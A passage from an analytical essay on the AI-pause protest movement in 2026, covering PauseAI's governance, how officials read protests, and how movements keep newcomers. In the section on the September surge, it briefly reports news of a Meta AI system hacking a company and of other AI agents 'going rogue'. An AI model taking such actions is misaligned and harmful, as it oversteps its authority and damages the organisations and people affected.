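| Overall strategy, including the demand for a pause | The executive, with the board's approval | The advisory council |
| Themes of international campaigns | The executive | Heads of chapters, whom it consults |
| How to run a campaign locally | The chapter | Local volunteers |
| Whether a new local group gets resources and a listing on the website | The head of the national chapter or the organizing director | The group, which applies |
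| Whether a chapter keeps the PauseAI name | The central organization | None specified |

Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and write that they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. Under PauseAI's rules, the executive and board would decide whether a better way had appeared. The advisory council could argue against them, but its members serve by invitation and follow the principle of "disagree and commit", which means they respect the executive's decisions once made. A chapter can add to PauseAI's public positions but not contradict them. The published rules do not mention a vote for ordinary volunteers on the demand, the strategy or the leadership.

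Volunteers can still have some influence. In September 2025, PauseAI made a small change to its public statement after feedback. National chapters may also have their own, more democratic rules. PauseAI France, for example, has more than a hundred paying members, and French associations usually hold general meetings where members vote.

Chapters have much more freedom over tactics. The French chapter collected pledges on AI safety from candidates in local elections and turned its campaign around the G7 summit into a kit that other chapters could reuse. This is closer to how protesters in Hong Kong found new tactics than to choosing tactics by vote.

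National representatives also meet regularly. According to a comment on da Rui and Fournes' essay, an Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would take catastrophic AI risk into account. At a meeting of the chapters, a representative who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could use such guidelines as cover, and gave examples of greenwashing. Ganz's theory would predict this from a team whose members have campaigned on different issues.

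In other respects PauseAI falls short of Ganz's conditions. Da Rui and Fournes describe it as one grant away from closing, so it lacks the varied income he recommends. A comment on *One year of PauseAI UK* pointed out that the British group relied on the central organization for its funding until the middle of 2026. A chapter funded this way may hesitate to tell the center that it is wrong. PauseAI's targets for chapters don't encourage joint decisions either. It asks a national chapter with up to twenty active members to bring in at least five sign-ups a month, which the chapter could do without involving its members in any decisions.

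#### The case for central control

PauseAI has good reason not to put its demand to a vote of its supporters. They join for different reasons, and in Australia many care less about extinction than about other complaints. A vote after a surge of new supporters could turn a campaign for a pause into a general campaign against AI. Da Rui and Fournes also worry that companies or political factions will try to take over the movement, and that one violent group using its name could destroy its reputation.

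Other organizations have survived this danger while letting members vote. In 2004, opponents of immigration tried to win control of the Sierra Club's board, and outside groups urged their followers to join and vote. Existing members turned out in unusually large numbers and defeated the attempt. PauseAI is much smaller, so a few hundred coordinated newcomers could swing a vote. It could reduce the risk by giving a vote only to people who have volunteered for, say, six months.

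Central control also lets a group act quickly. Three executives can agree on a new tactic in an afternoon, and PauseAI has a rapid-response system for telling its volunteers what to do about sudden news, first used when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model in 2026. A group organized like this is unlikely to freeze for lack of someone with the authority to propose a new tactic.

A movement can have a center that gives instructions without having a membership that can decide together, or the reverse. The organizers of the 1963 march had a good deal of both capacities. In PauseAI, the people who regularly practice making decisions together are the executive, the council and the heads of chapters, probably a few dozen in all. If network internalities come from such practice, most volunteers will have gained few of them outside their local groups.

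This would matter most when the leaders needed volunteers to accept something unpopular. Suppose several governments offered a treaty that limited the largest training runs but let companies keep improving their existing models. PauseAI's executive could endorse it at once, which the delegates from Gezi Park could not have done. But volunteers who disagreed could just stop coming, since unlike employees they have no salary to lose. Polletta's argument implies that more of them would stay if they had taken part in the decision, even on the losing side.

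People can also easily mistake a discussion for a decision. The London march of February 2026 ended with an assembly, and da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee disputed this in the comments, recalling that people shared their concerns at tables of about eight and that someone then summarized them all in one long list. Before the march, the organizing groups had already agreed to demand a pause. On this account, the assembly didn't decide anything, though it may have been a good way for strangers to meet.

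### Two organizations with one name

PauseAI's licence lets it take the name away from a chapter that damages the others. The licence seems to have come too late to apply to PauseAI US. PauseAI had once presented the American group as part of the network it coordinated, but the two were separate organizations by the time PauseAI adopted its charter.

Later in 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. Its statement, which readers debated under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, concerned how campaigners should speak about people who work for AI companies. PauseAI wanted them to criticize people's actions but not their characters. PauseAI US believed in confronting employees and telling them their work was morally wrong. Movements often contain both approaches, and some readers saw room for a conciliatory group and a confrontational one.

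The shared name makes this division of labor difficult. As a reader of da Rui and Fournes' essay pointed out, anything good or bad that one group does will affect how people see the other, and disclaimers are unlikely to change that while the groups share a name. Economists call this an externality. Each group chooses its own tone and gets the benefits, such as donations from people who like it, but some of the harm falls on the other group. Each therefore has less reason to be careful than a single organization would.

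Neither group could easily resolve the dispute. PauseAI could change its own name, but it would lose three years of public recognition, and some readers thought the change would reward the behavior PauseAI objected to. Another reader suggested that a funder broker a deal in which PauseAI US gave up the name and its director started a new organization. PauseAI's executive had no authority to impose such a deal on PauseAI US. The two groups had developed together without a procedure both would accept for settling serious disagreements. Tufekci describes this kind of gap, though here it lay between two organizations with formal leaders.

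The confusion could be damaging in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. A congressional aide who has met volunteers from PauseAI US may assume that they speak for the international group, and an American who wants to volunteer has to tell the two organizations apart. PauseAI told supporters in the United States that it looked forward to working with them, but it had disowned the leaders of PauseAI US.

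### Changes after September 2026

The surge of support changed what the campaigns did more than how they made decisions. Irreplaceable's walkout, for example, was a new tactic for the cause. PauseAI made the main changes to its governance before the surge, between December 2025 and the following spring, and it has not announced a vote for the people who joined afterward.

The most visible events in London during the autumn were all street protests, but three months is too short a time to tell whether this was the beginning of a tactical freeze. The evidence against a freeze is that different groups organized the protests, the crowds were still growing in November, and the same groups were also lobbying politicians. Lack of money could also explain the pattern, because a march is cheap compared with a lawsuit or an election campaign. Gates argued in November that grassroots groups were badly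 underfunded, and that scarcity can make an organization too cautious to act on its ambitions.

The same month, Grace (2026) proposed in *Memo* a membership organization called Firebell that would give members more control over tactics. People would join by endorsing a short statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. The statement would be the same for everyone, partly to stop the message from drifting. Members would collect ways to "make noise" about the danger, such as writing to friends or ringing bells outside AI companies when those companies take a dangerous step, and could add new ideas and vote on them. Like the voting on LIHKG, this could help people find a tactic that works, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to accept an offer from a government.

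## What a protest tells those in power

Most marches influence officials mainly by signaling what a movement could do next. The marches themselves do not force anyone to act. Nor would Firebell's members stop anyone from training a model by ringing bells outside an AI company, as Grace suggested they might. A minister has a reason to listen if she expects the marchers to vote against her, but she can safely do nothing if she expects them to go home and forget about the issue.

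### What a movement might be able to do

Tufekci compares a movement's capacities to muscles. Muscles built through exercise can also carry groceries, and a movement that can hold a large march may be able to use the same abilities for something else. She focuses on three capacities that people in power have reason to care about.

Narrative capacity is the ability to get attention for an issue, explain it on the movement's own terms, and persuade the public that the complaint is legitimate. Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence, built a great deal of it without much formal organization. In one poll that Tufekci cites, the share of young Americans who thought the police treated Black people unfairly rose from 42% to 63% in the year after a neighborhood watchman killed the teenager Trayvon Martin. But attention fades, and officials can sometimes just wait for that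 to happen. According to Schneier's *Book Review*, the authorities in Hong Kong did this during an earlier wave of protest by pulling back the police, which left protesters with no dramatic videos to share.

Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt normal business and keep doing so despite arrests or a public backlash. In the Montgomery bus boycott, thousands of Black residents had to find another way to get to work for a year.

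Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to make politicians lose votes, money or a nomination, or to change how institutions behave. American politicians who want to cut spending rarely propose cutting Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. They know, even without a march to remind them, that older people vote and would punish them for it.

A movement can have one capacity and lack the others. Occupy Wall Street made inequality a major subject of public debate, but almost no politician lost a seat because of it, and Tufekci found no substantive change in policy over the next four years. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, was less spectacular but had more influence on Congress. Its supporters were often wrong about what a bill contained, but they knew which committee could block it and whom to call. They also ran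 candidates against Republicans who disagreed with them, and many Republicans moved to the right to avoid such a challenge.

Occupy's participants mostly distrusted elections, so they did not try to build the electoral capacity that the Tea Party built. Tufekci acknowledges that the Tea Party also had wealthy donors, but points out that donors could not make people vote in a primary.

### What officials can see in a crowd

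Officials can't observe these capacities directly, so they have to judge from what a movement does in public. In *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements try to display four qualities:

- Worthiness means that the participants seem to deserve a hearing. Neat clothes, calm behavior and the presence of clergy or parents with children all help.
- Unity means that they want the same thing, which they can show with matching banners or a common slogan.
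- Numbers means how many people take part, whether they march or sign a petition.
- Commitment means how much they will put up with. Marching in heavy rain shows some commitment, and risking prison shows far more.

A movement that is weak in one quality can partly make up for it with another. A hunger strike by ten people, for example, shows strong commitment even though the group is small.

Commitment is hard to fake because showing it takes effort or involves risk. Tufekci borrows an example from biology, in which a gazelle that notices a lion leaps straight up. The leap wastes energy and makes the gazelle easier to see, but a weak gazelle could not jump that high, so the lion does better to chase another one. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no effort or risk to send. A movement is engaging in cheap talk when it announces that it will defeat every politician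 who opposes it, whereas rallies in the districts of hundreds of vulnerable politicians show that voters there care enough to turn up.

The risk of an act of protest depends on the political situation, not on the effort it takes. Tufekci notes that the artist Ai Weiwei took a greater risk by tweeting in China than she did by joining antiwar marches in the United States.

### Why easier assembly weakens a crowd as evidence

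If almost any movement can fill a square, a full square is little evidence that a movement is strong. Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief in light of new evidence, lets us work out how little. Suppose an official wants to know whether a movement is strong enough to threaten her at the next election. After she sees a full square,

new odds that it is strong = old odds × (chance that a strong movement fills the square ÷ chance that a weak one does)

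As a made-up example, suppose that before the internet, strong movements filled the square 80% of the time and weak ones only 10%, because a weak movement couldn't hire the buses or reach enough people. A full square then multiplied the odds that the movement was strong by 8. If online tools let weak movements fill the square 60% of the time, and strong ones still fill it 80% of the time, the same crowd multiplies those odds by only about 1.3.

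If the official initially put the chance that the movement was strong at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), it rises to 67% (2 to 1) in the first case but only to 25% (1 to 3) in the second. The second crowd is just as large and may care just as much, but she has learned much less about what its members can do next.

Online tools help strong movements too. If a strong movement now fills the square with probability 0.95, a full square multiplies the odds that the movement is strong by 1.6, which is still not much. An empty square now divides those odds by 8 (0.4 ÷ 0.05), up from 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). A campaign that calls a protest therefore gains less from a good turnout than it once would have, and may lose more from a poor one.

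Tufekci uses this kind of reasoning, without the arithmetic, to explain why the huge marches of February 2003 did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. Organizers could already use the internet to gather a crowd, and she thinks officials judged correctly that they could ignore the marches without losing an election. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress had authorized the war four months earlier and polls showed that most Americans supported it. A march that took years to prepare might have failed too.

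Tufekci's account of the 2012 campaign against two copyright bills is more convincing. Members of Congress received thousands of phone calls and, as one staffer told her, "freaked out". But Google and the blogging site Tumblr had offered home-page visitors free calls to their representatives. The calls were better evidence of what large internet companies could do than of what the callers could do on their own, and she expected a second, similar campaign to frighten Congress less.

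The internet can also make a crowd more informative. About 150 people protested against the police in Cairo in January 2010, and a few thousand did so on the same day a year later, in a city of seven million. By then, hundreds of thousands of Egyptians had publicly accepted a Facebook invitation to the second protest, in a country where opposing the government was dangerous. An official who counted only the people in the square would have badly underestimated the movement.

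### How officials respond in practice

Real officials don't calculate odds, and they are often wrong about what voters want. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they frequently misjudged opinion in their own districts (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2019). This gives campaigners an opportunity, because an official who doesn't know what voters think can learn from a protest or a letter.

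Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested Tilly's four qualities on Belgian national and regional legislators in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed the legislators television news reports about a demonstration and varied how worthy, united, numerous and committed the demonstrators appeared. They then asked the legislators how important the issue was, what position they took on it, and what they intended to do. The reports affected all three answers, and numbers and unity had the most influence. Legislators' existing views also had a large effect, but the study found no sign that the protest persuaded only those who already sympathized.

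Wouters and Walgrave controlled what the legislators saw, so differences between the protests probably explain the different answers. But saying what you intend to do after watching a news report is much easier than voting against your party. The experiment also did not vary how easily the organizers had gathered the crowd, so it didn't test whether legislators discount a crowd organized online.

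In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan measured how emails from supporters of a bill affected legislators' actual votes. Two groups were asking supporters to email New Hampshire legislators in favor of a smoke-free workplace bill, and Bergan randomly chose which legislators the supporters would email. The emails raised the chance that a legislator voted for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points. In a later Michigan experiment, Bergan and Richard Cole found that phone calls from constituents raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points.

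These are large effects for messages that take so little effort to send, and they are evidence against the idea that officials ignore such messages. But New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, each representing only about 3,000 people, with little or no staff. A few emails might be most of what such a legislator hears about a bill. A member of the US House represents more than 700,000 people and has staff to sort the mail. The smoking bill was also a smaller request than a halt to frontier AI development, which would set a legislator against some of the richest companies in the world.

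In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues used the weather to study the effect of rallies. The Tea Party held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and rain kept many people at home in some places. The researchers compared those places with others that had been about as likely to get rain but stayed dry. In the dry places, the local movement was stronger afterward, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote.

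This is the best evidence here that protest can change policy, because rain is unrelated to how conservative a place already was. But neighboring places often get rain on the same day, so there were fewer independent comparisons than rallies, and rain may also have reduced news coverage or spoiled the mood at the rallies.

The Tea Party result complicates Tufekci's argument. The rallies were organized mostly online in about two months, yet they had a lasting effect. Madestam and colleagues concluded that they worked partly by changing people's views and building local groups, not only by revealing opinions people already had. An official who dismissed a quickly assembled crowd in 2009 as harmless would have been wrong. The crowd became dangerous to incumbents because its members spent the next year and a half working on elections.

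LaGina Gause comes closest to testing whether officials consider how hard it is for people to protest. In *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), she found that American legislators were more likely to support protesters' demands when the protesters had fewer resources. She argues that protesting is harder for these people, so legislators infer that they care more. The finding is what we would expect if legislators consider a protest's difficulty as well as its size, though poorer groups may differ from richer ones in other ways too.

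### How large the AI protests have been

Attendance figures for AI protests are rough, as the two London marches at the end of 2026 show. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, put the PauseAI march of 21 November at "hundreds". *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put it at close to a thousand, as did Mills. The reports don't necessarily conflict, since 900 people would fit both descriptions. But none of them explains who counted, and round numbers often come from organizers, so 1,000 is best treated as the upper end.

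The reports are more consistent about 5 December. *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026), by the Italian news agency LaPresse, describes hundreds of people outside the BBC. The organizers called the protest one of the largest demonstrations against AI so far.

| Event | Organizer | Attendance | Source of the figure | Main capacity shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Google DeepMind's London office, 2023 | PauseAI UK | 2 | Foot, quoting one of the two | Very little |
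| March in London, February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | About 300 | PauseAI UK; CiudadCCS has "more than 300" | Narrative |
| National walkout, 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable | About two dozen at OpenAI, one of some 50 sites | KQED | Narrative, with a hint of electoral |
| March in London, 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; CiudadCCS; Mills | Narrative |
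| March in London, 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug, with over 30 other groups | Hundreds | LaPresse; Mills | Narrative, with some institutional potential |

The table leaves out two events without attendance counts. Foot and IBTimes UK reported on the September protest at Downing Street without estimating its size, and they disagree on whether it was on the 15th or the 16th. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* announced a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese embassy, with others the same day in San Francisco, New York and Washington. The organizers wanted President Trump and President Xi to agree to end the AI race when they met in China the following week.

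### Whether attendance doubles every seven months

PauseAI UK made its claim about doubling before the surge of September 2026, so the November march is a fair test of it. If 300 people came in February, then nine months later the group should have expected

300 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 730 people

An attendance of 600 or 1,000 would count as "hundreds", but 1,000 would exceed the prediction and 600 would fall a little short. The march is therefore consistent with the claim but can't confirm it.

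The February total is also a problematic baseline, because about half of those marchers came through Pull the Plug, whereas PauseAI UK organized the November march alone. PauseAI's growth is much faster if we compare November with only its half of the February crowd.

| People in February | People in November | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (everyone) | 600 | 9 months |
| 300 (everyone) | 1,000 | 5.2 months |
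| 150 (PauseAI's half) | 600 | 4.5 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's half) | 1,000 | 3.3 months |

The true figure could be anywhere in this range. Some of Pull the Plug's supporters may also have come in November, which would make the last two rows too generous. The most dramatic AI news in the group's history came between the two marches, so the growth may have been a single jump rather than steady doubling.

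One of PauseAI UK's scenarios for success includes a march of a million people in Westminster. Even if attendance doubles every seven months, growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years, until about September 2032. PauseAI UK expects a serious AI accident to bring people out much sooner. A mild version of such an event happened in September 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign, but at most about 1,000 marched two months later.

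### What officials could infer from the autumn's protests

Nearly all of these events showed narrative capacity. On the day of the Downing Street protest, by Foot's dating, the British prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" about AI. That was notable from a senior minister, but she meant warnings from people "at the forefront" of developing the technology, not from protesters. Jacob Coxon had given up a job at Anthropic, which made his accusation a stronger signal than the same accusation from a protester who had given up an afternoon to stand outside Downing Street. The campaigns probably helped keep the subject in the news, but we can't tell how much of the government's concern was due to them.

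Haigh's remarks also required little of the government. According to CiudadCCS, a mid-October House of Commons Library report noted that Britain still had no law specifically about AI. A month is too short to pass such a law, so its absence does not show that the government ignored the issue.

Irreplaceable called its October event a walkout. A walkout disrupts an employer or a university if enough people leave, but about two dozen people with signs on a San Francisco street would not have disrupted OpenAI. The event's geographic spread was more promising. Members of Congress answer to local voters, and protests in 50 cities and campuses, two weeks before the midterm elections, could show many members that people in their area cared.

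The turnout at OpenAI weakens this reading. Tufekci puts the Tea Party's first big day at more than half a million people and over 500 rallies, or about 1,000 people at each. If every site in the AI walkout drew as few people as the one at OpenAI, the national total was about 1,200. Other sites may have drawn many more, and KQED gives no total. But OpenAI's headquarters was an obvious target in a city full of people who follow AI closely, so a small crowd there should lower an official's estimate.

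Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, noting that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 before "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Later that year, voters also approved the freeze in most of the states that held a ballot on it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in its favor. A politician who doubted whether the people in Central Park would vote could look at the ballot results. AI campaigners would have similar evidence if voters approved a freeze on a state ballot, or if a member of Congress lost a seat after opposing one.

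The November and December marches in London differed most in unity. PauseAI UK, which marched in November, has one main demand, while the December marchers had many different complaints. Wouters and Walgrave's results suggest that the November march was more likely to persuade a legislator who saw it on the news.

The December march had a different strength in its partners, which included Amnesty International UK and Campaign Against Climate Change. These groups already have members, staff and lobbying experience. If they gave AI serious attention, they could provide capacity that a new group would need years to build, but there is little sign so far that they have. Even if 900 people marched, that is only about 30 for each group involved, so most groups probably endorsed the march without bringing many members. The march wasn't disruptive either, since police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon,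 according to Mills.

### What a politician would need to see

Saskia Bricmont, the member of the European Parliament who asked PauseAI for more public support, would learn little from a march in London, however large. She represents French-speaking Belgians, and people in Britain can't vote in European elections, so she would learn more from fifty letters from Liège and Namur than from a thousand people in Whitehall.

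Her request committed her to nothing. PauseAI could find out how serious she was by asking how many of her own voters would have to write to her before she acted, what she would do, and when. If she named a number and an action, the group would have a target, and she would find it awkward to back out. A vague answer would suggest that something other than a lack of public support was stopping her.

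PauseAI UK addresses this problem in another of its scenarios for success, in which 20 volunteers in every parliamentary constituency email their member of Parliament and all turn up to the same meeting. The group models this on the American sugar lobby. It quotes a politician who received five weeks of calls from people in the district who made pumps or boxes for sugar producers, and from mayors whose towns depended on those producers. The callers were easy to identify as voters and had a strong reason to remember how the politician acted.

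Britain has 650 constituencies, so the plan would take 13,000 volunteers. If the November marchers had been spread evenly across constituencies, each member of Parliament would have had one or two of them, but many probably lived in or near London. Twenty people in one member's office would be a stronger electoral signal to that member than the whole march. The march could still help produce such meetings if the organizers collected postcodes, as Pull the Plug did on its sign-up form for December. The organizers could then introduce marchers from the same constituency to each other and help them book an appointment with their member.

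## Whether movements keep the people a surge brings

How much a campaign gains from a surge of attention depends on absorption, meaning how many newcomers become lasting, active members. A marcher who gave a postcode in December, for example, may have lost interest by the time an organizer calls in March.

### The moment of the whirlwind

Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising* (2016) is a well-known guide to absorption, and PauseAI's leaders draw on it. The Englers are brothers, one a writer and the other an organizer, and they try to combine two traditions of American protest. Saul Alinsky, a Chicago organizer, built neighborhood groups slowly through churches and other institutions, and chose fights he expected to win. The political scientist Frances Fox Piven thought poor people had won the most during short periods of mass disruption, which no organizer could schedule.

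The Englers think a movement can prepare for such a period even if it can't choose the date. In their account, a trigger event, such as an accident or a shocking arrest, suddenly makes many people want to act, and for a short time far more turn up than the movement's members could have recruited. The Englers call this the moment of the whirlwind, a phrase from Nicholas von Hoffman, a member of Alinsky's own staff. In 1961 von Hoffman held a meeting in Chicago for Freedom Riders, who had challenged segregation on Southern buses, and the size of the crowd astonished him. He told Alinsky they should drop their plans and guide a movement instead. Alinsky agreed, and that summer the group sent dozens of busloads of Black residents to register to vote.

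A prepared movement gives newcomers something to do together, such as a protest, and then invites them to a mass training. A few trainers can teach a hundred people the movement's story, strategy and rules in a weekend. The trainees form local teams, which plan actions without asking permission, and a dramatic one may start another surge. The teams stay roughly consistent because the founders settled the strategy and rules in advance, which the Englers call frontloading.

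Their main example is Otpor, a Serbian youth movement that about a dozen students founded in 1998 to oppose Slobodan Milošević. After a protest, Otpor signed up people who had shown interest, trained them, and had them plan a protest of their own. It had tens of thousands of members by the time Milošević fell in October 2000.

The protests are a form of mobilizing, and the trainings are a form of organizing if the trainees go on to lead. The Englers' method provides much less individual attention than Han's, because a trainer with a hundred people in the room can't learn why each of them came. But it can reach many more people than one-to-one conversations can. Suppose a campaign gains 30,000 supporters in a week. Talking with each of them for half an hour would take 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one organizer. If 3% of them accepted an invitation to a training,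 nine sessions of a hundred people would be enough to train them.

Two nuclear accidents suggest that a trigger event also needs a movement to make use of it. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted down, and the public hardly reacted. In 1979, after years of protest against nuclear power, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and a huge demonstration followed in Washington within six weeks. The movement's preparation can't explain the whole difference, because the second accident was also more frightening at the time. The governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave.

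### Objections to absorbing people quickly

McAlevey has doubts about relying on the activists who come forward first, and these apply to mass trainings. A movement can fill many trainings without reaching anyone who disagrees with it. The Englers' method also has no equivalent of the structure test. A team that plans a lively protest shows that its own members are keen but learns little about everyone else in the district.

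The Englers could reply that organizers in a union drive know exactly whom they have to win over, while those in a national movement do not. A group that spends the first month looking for trusted local leaders may also miss the surge. This is a good defense of their approach to the first few weeks, but a movement that wants to win elections will still have to persuade skeptical people later.

Frontloading causes a different problem when the original plan runs out, because members may have no way to replace it. The Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group that later became a partner in Irreplaceable's walkout, used this model. After its sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018, it grew to several hundred local groups within about two years. William Lawrence, one of its founders, later argued that these groups had no democratic way to make a new strategy together.

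Piven's objection is nearly the opposite of McAlevey's. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), she and Richard Cloward argued that organizers often wasted periods of unrest by signing up members instead of helping people disrupt more. The membership organizations outlived the unrest but had little power without it. On this view, a pause campaign that spent the autumn of 2026 on trainings could keep its people and still lose its best chance to influence a government. But disruption seems less promising for the pause campaigns than for the strikers and tenants Piven and Cloward studied, because few of the campaigns' supporters can withhold anything AI companies need.

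### After the Women's March and after Occupy

On 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump first took office, several million Americans joined Women's Marches in hundreds of towns and cities. Leah Gose and Theda Skocpol studied what followed in *Resist, Persist, and Transform* (2019), using fieldwork and questionnaires, much of it from Pennsylvania. Thousands of local groups formed around that time, and their members were mostly middle-class white women in middle age or older. Many groups met regularly, pressed Congress not to repeal the Affordable Care Act, and then worked on the 2018 elections.

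Some of these groups had started before the march, within days of the November election, so the trigger event was Trump's victory. The march helped people who were already upset find each other, and some founders met on the bus to a march. The march's organizers also asked participants to hold small follow-up meetings, which they called huddles. Meanwhile, former congressional staffers had published the *Indivisible* guide, which explained how a few constituents could put pressure on their own representative. New groups had instructions to follow, a local representative to pressure and an election to work toward in less than two years.

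It is harder to establish how many of the groups lasted. Indivisible, the national organization that grew out of the guide, listed close to 6,000 groups in 2017 and only about 1,000 by the 2024 election. By those totals, about one in six survived, but the true rate could be higher or lower because the first total included groups that did little beyond registering and the second may include groups that formed later. Skocpol and Caroline Tervo argued in 2021 that Indivisible's national office had raised a great deal of money and spent too little of it on local groups. If they are right, some groups may have folded for lack of help that the movement could have paid for.

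Even if only one in six groups survived, that would have left a thousand, or about two for every congressional district. The number of groups more than doubled in the year after Trump won again. New members had existing groups to join, and some of the people who met them had organized before.

Occupy Wall Street kept far less of its structure. At its height in autumn 2011 it had camps or assemblies in hundreds of places, but the New York assembly stopped working within months of losing Zuccotti Park. Most assemblies depended on a camp, so an eviction took away their meeting place, their daily work and their easiest way to meet new people.

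Many Occupy participants went on to other efforts. Ruth Milkman, Stephanie Luce and Penny Lewis surveyed and interviewed participants in New York for *Changing the Subject* (2013) and found that experienced activists had been central to the movement. Such people tend to have another campaign to go to. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Occupy's networks organized a large volunteer relief effort. Other participants formed a group that bought people's debts cheaply and cancelled them. Its successor, the Debt Collective, supported former students of a failed for-profit college chain who refused to repay their loans in 2015. In 2022 the federal government cancelled $5.8 billion owed by the chain's former students.

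Occupy's theme also spread through groups it did not control. Fast-food workers in New York went on strike for $15 an hour in November 2012, with help from the community group New York Communities for Change. The same group appears on a later version of Irreplaceable's list of partners for the October 2026 walkout.

The comparison suggests that small local groups with a definite task keep people better, but it doesn't separate the effect of that structure from other differences between the movements. The women who started groups in 2017 often had years of practice from running school committees or church events, and they could work within one of the two main parties. Occupy's younger participants mostly distrusted both parties. Occupy might still have lost most of its assemblies if it had used the 2017 groups' methods.

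### How a small core survives between waves

The sociologist Verta Taylor showed that a movement can lose nearly all its supporters and still affect the next wave of activism. Her 1989 article, *Social Movement Continuity*, examined the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s, years in which many historians had assumed it was dead. She described it as in abeyance, a holding period in which a small organization keeps a cause alive while the public isn't interested.

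Her main case was the National Woman's Party, which had fought for the vote and then campaigned for an Equal Rights Amendment from 1923. By the 1950s it had shrunk to a small circle of mostly older, educated and well-off white women. Taylor identified five features that let such a group survive: members who stay for a long time, intense commitment, exclusivity, centralized leadership and a rich culture of its own. That culture includes friendships and rituals that make membership rewarding when victories are rare. Some members of the party lived together at its headquarters in Washington.

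The party lobbied successfully to include sex discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Some of its members joined the National Organization for Women, founded in 1966, which endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment a year later. The new wave thus inherited the party's demand for the amendment, along with experienced people and contacts in Congress.

The exclusiveness that kept the party together during abeyance also kept out working-class and Black women and left it poorly suited to mass recruitment. A pause group could face the same trade-off. Long friendships and a specialized vocabulary, for example, could help twenty committed people get through five quiet years but put off twenty thousand newcomers in the sixth.

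Pause campaigners may also think they don't have five quiet years, let alone the more than four decades the women's movement waited between winning the vote and its next mass wave. Gates, who founded the advocacy group Humans in Control, thinks there is probably little time left to slow down AI. If so, surviving in abeyance would preserve the organization without achieving its purpose. If AI progresses more slowly than that, a surviving core could be the most valuable thing the surge of 2026 leaves behind.

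### What set off the surge of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the clearest trigger event, but concern had been growing for weeks. In August, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) had already petitioned the European Union to lead efforts toward a temporary pause. The petition opened with news that a Meta AI system had hacked a company, which it called the third case in a few weeks of an AI system going rogue. Foot attributes PauseAI UK's new support partly to stories about AI agents hacking companies.

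Coxon's post then spread very widely. It had more than 70 million views within days, according to Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, an open letter to Congress by a woman named Mariah. The number of people who saw it may be smaller, since one person can view a post several times.

The response from inside the industry probably mattered as much as the post. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Public agreement from a senior colleague made it much harder for the company to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Mariah's letter also cited a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an open letter in which nearly 1,400 AI employees asked the US government to pace the automation of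 AI research. Calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives drew still more attention, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

This fits the Englers' description of a trigger event, except that insiders supplied both the shock and the explanation. Campaigners did little to start it, but their preparation could have affected how many people found a group to join. PauseAI's name probably helped, since anyone who searched for a way to pause AI would find the group.

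### Who joined, and what the campaigns asked of them

| Campaign | What it asked newcomers to do | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK | Sign up to the campaign | Tens of thousands within days, according to Foot |
| PauseAI (international) | Apply to volunteer | About 200 a month before the surge; none for the months since |
| Irreplaceable's walkout | Sign the demand, then join or host a walkout | No total for sign-ups; rallies in 50 cities and campuses |
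| Irreplaceable's online poll | Say whether a researcher's warning made them more worried | 122 on 22 September, toward a goal of 5,000 |
| Three open letters on Resistbot | Sign by text message | 1,149 signatures |
| Team Human | Endorse a statement calling for a global slowdown | None on its sign-up page |

The largest number in the table, "tens of thousands", is also the vaguest, because Foot's article does not explain where it came from or what signing up involved. Someone who typed an email address into a form would count the same as someone who offered to run a local group. The three Resistbot letters have exact totals, but their demands differed, and one person could have signed all of them.

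Some of these requests were very small. Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* (2026) quoted a warning from an Anthropic researcher and asked for a yes or no. People who answered might then receive updates from the group. The poll was a way to build a mailing list, and a "yes" shows only that the warning worried the person who answered. The poll could still be useful if the next email invited them to a meeting.

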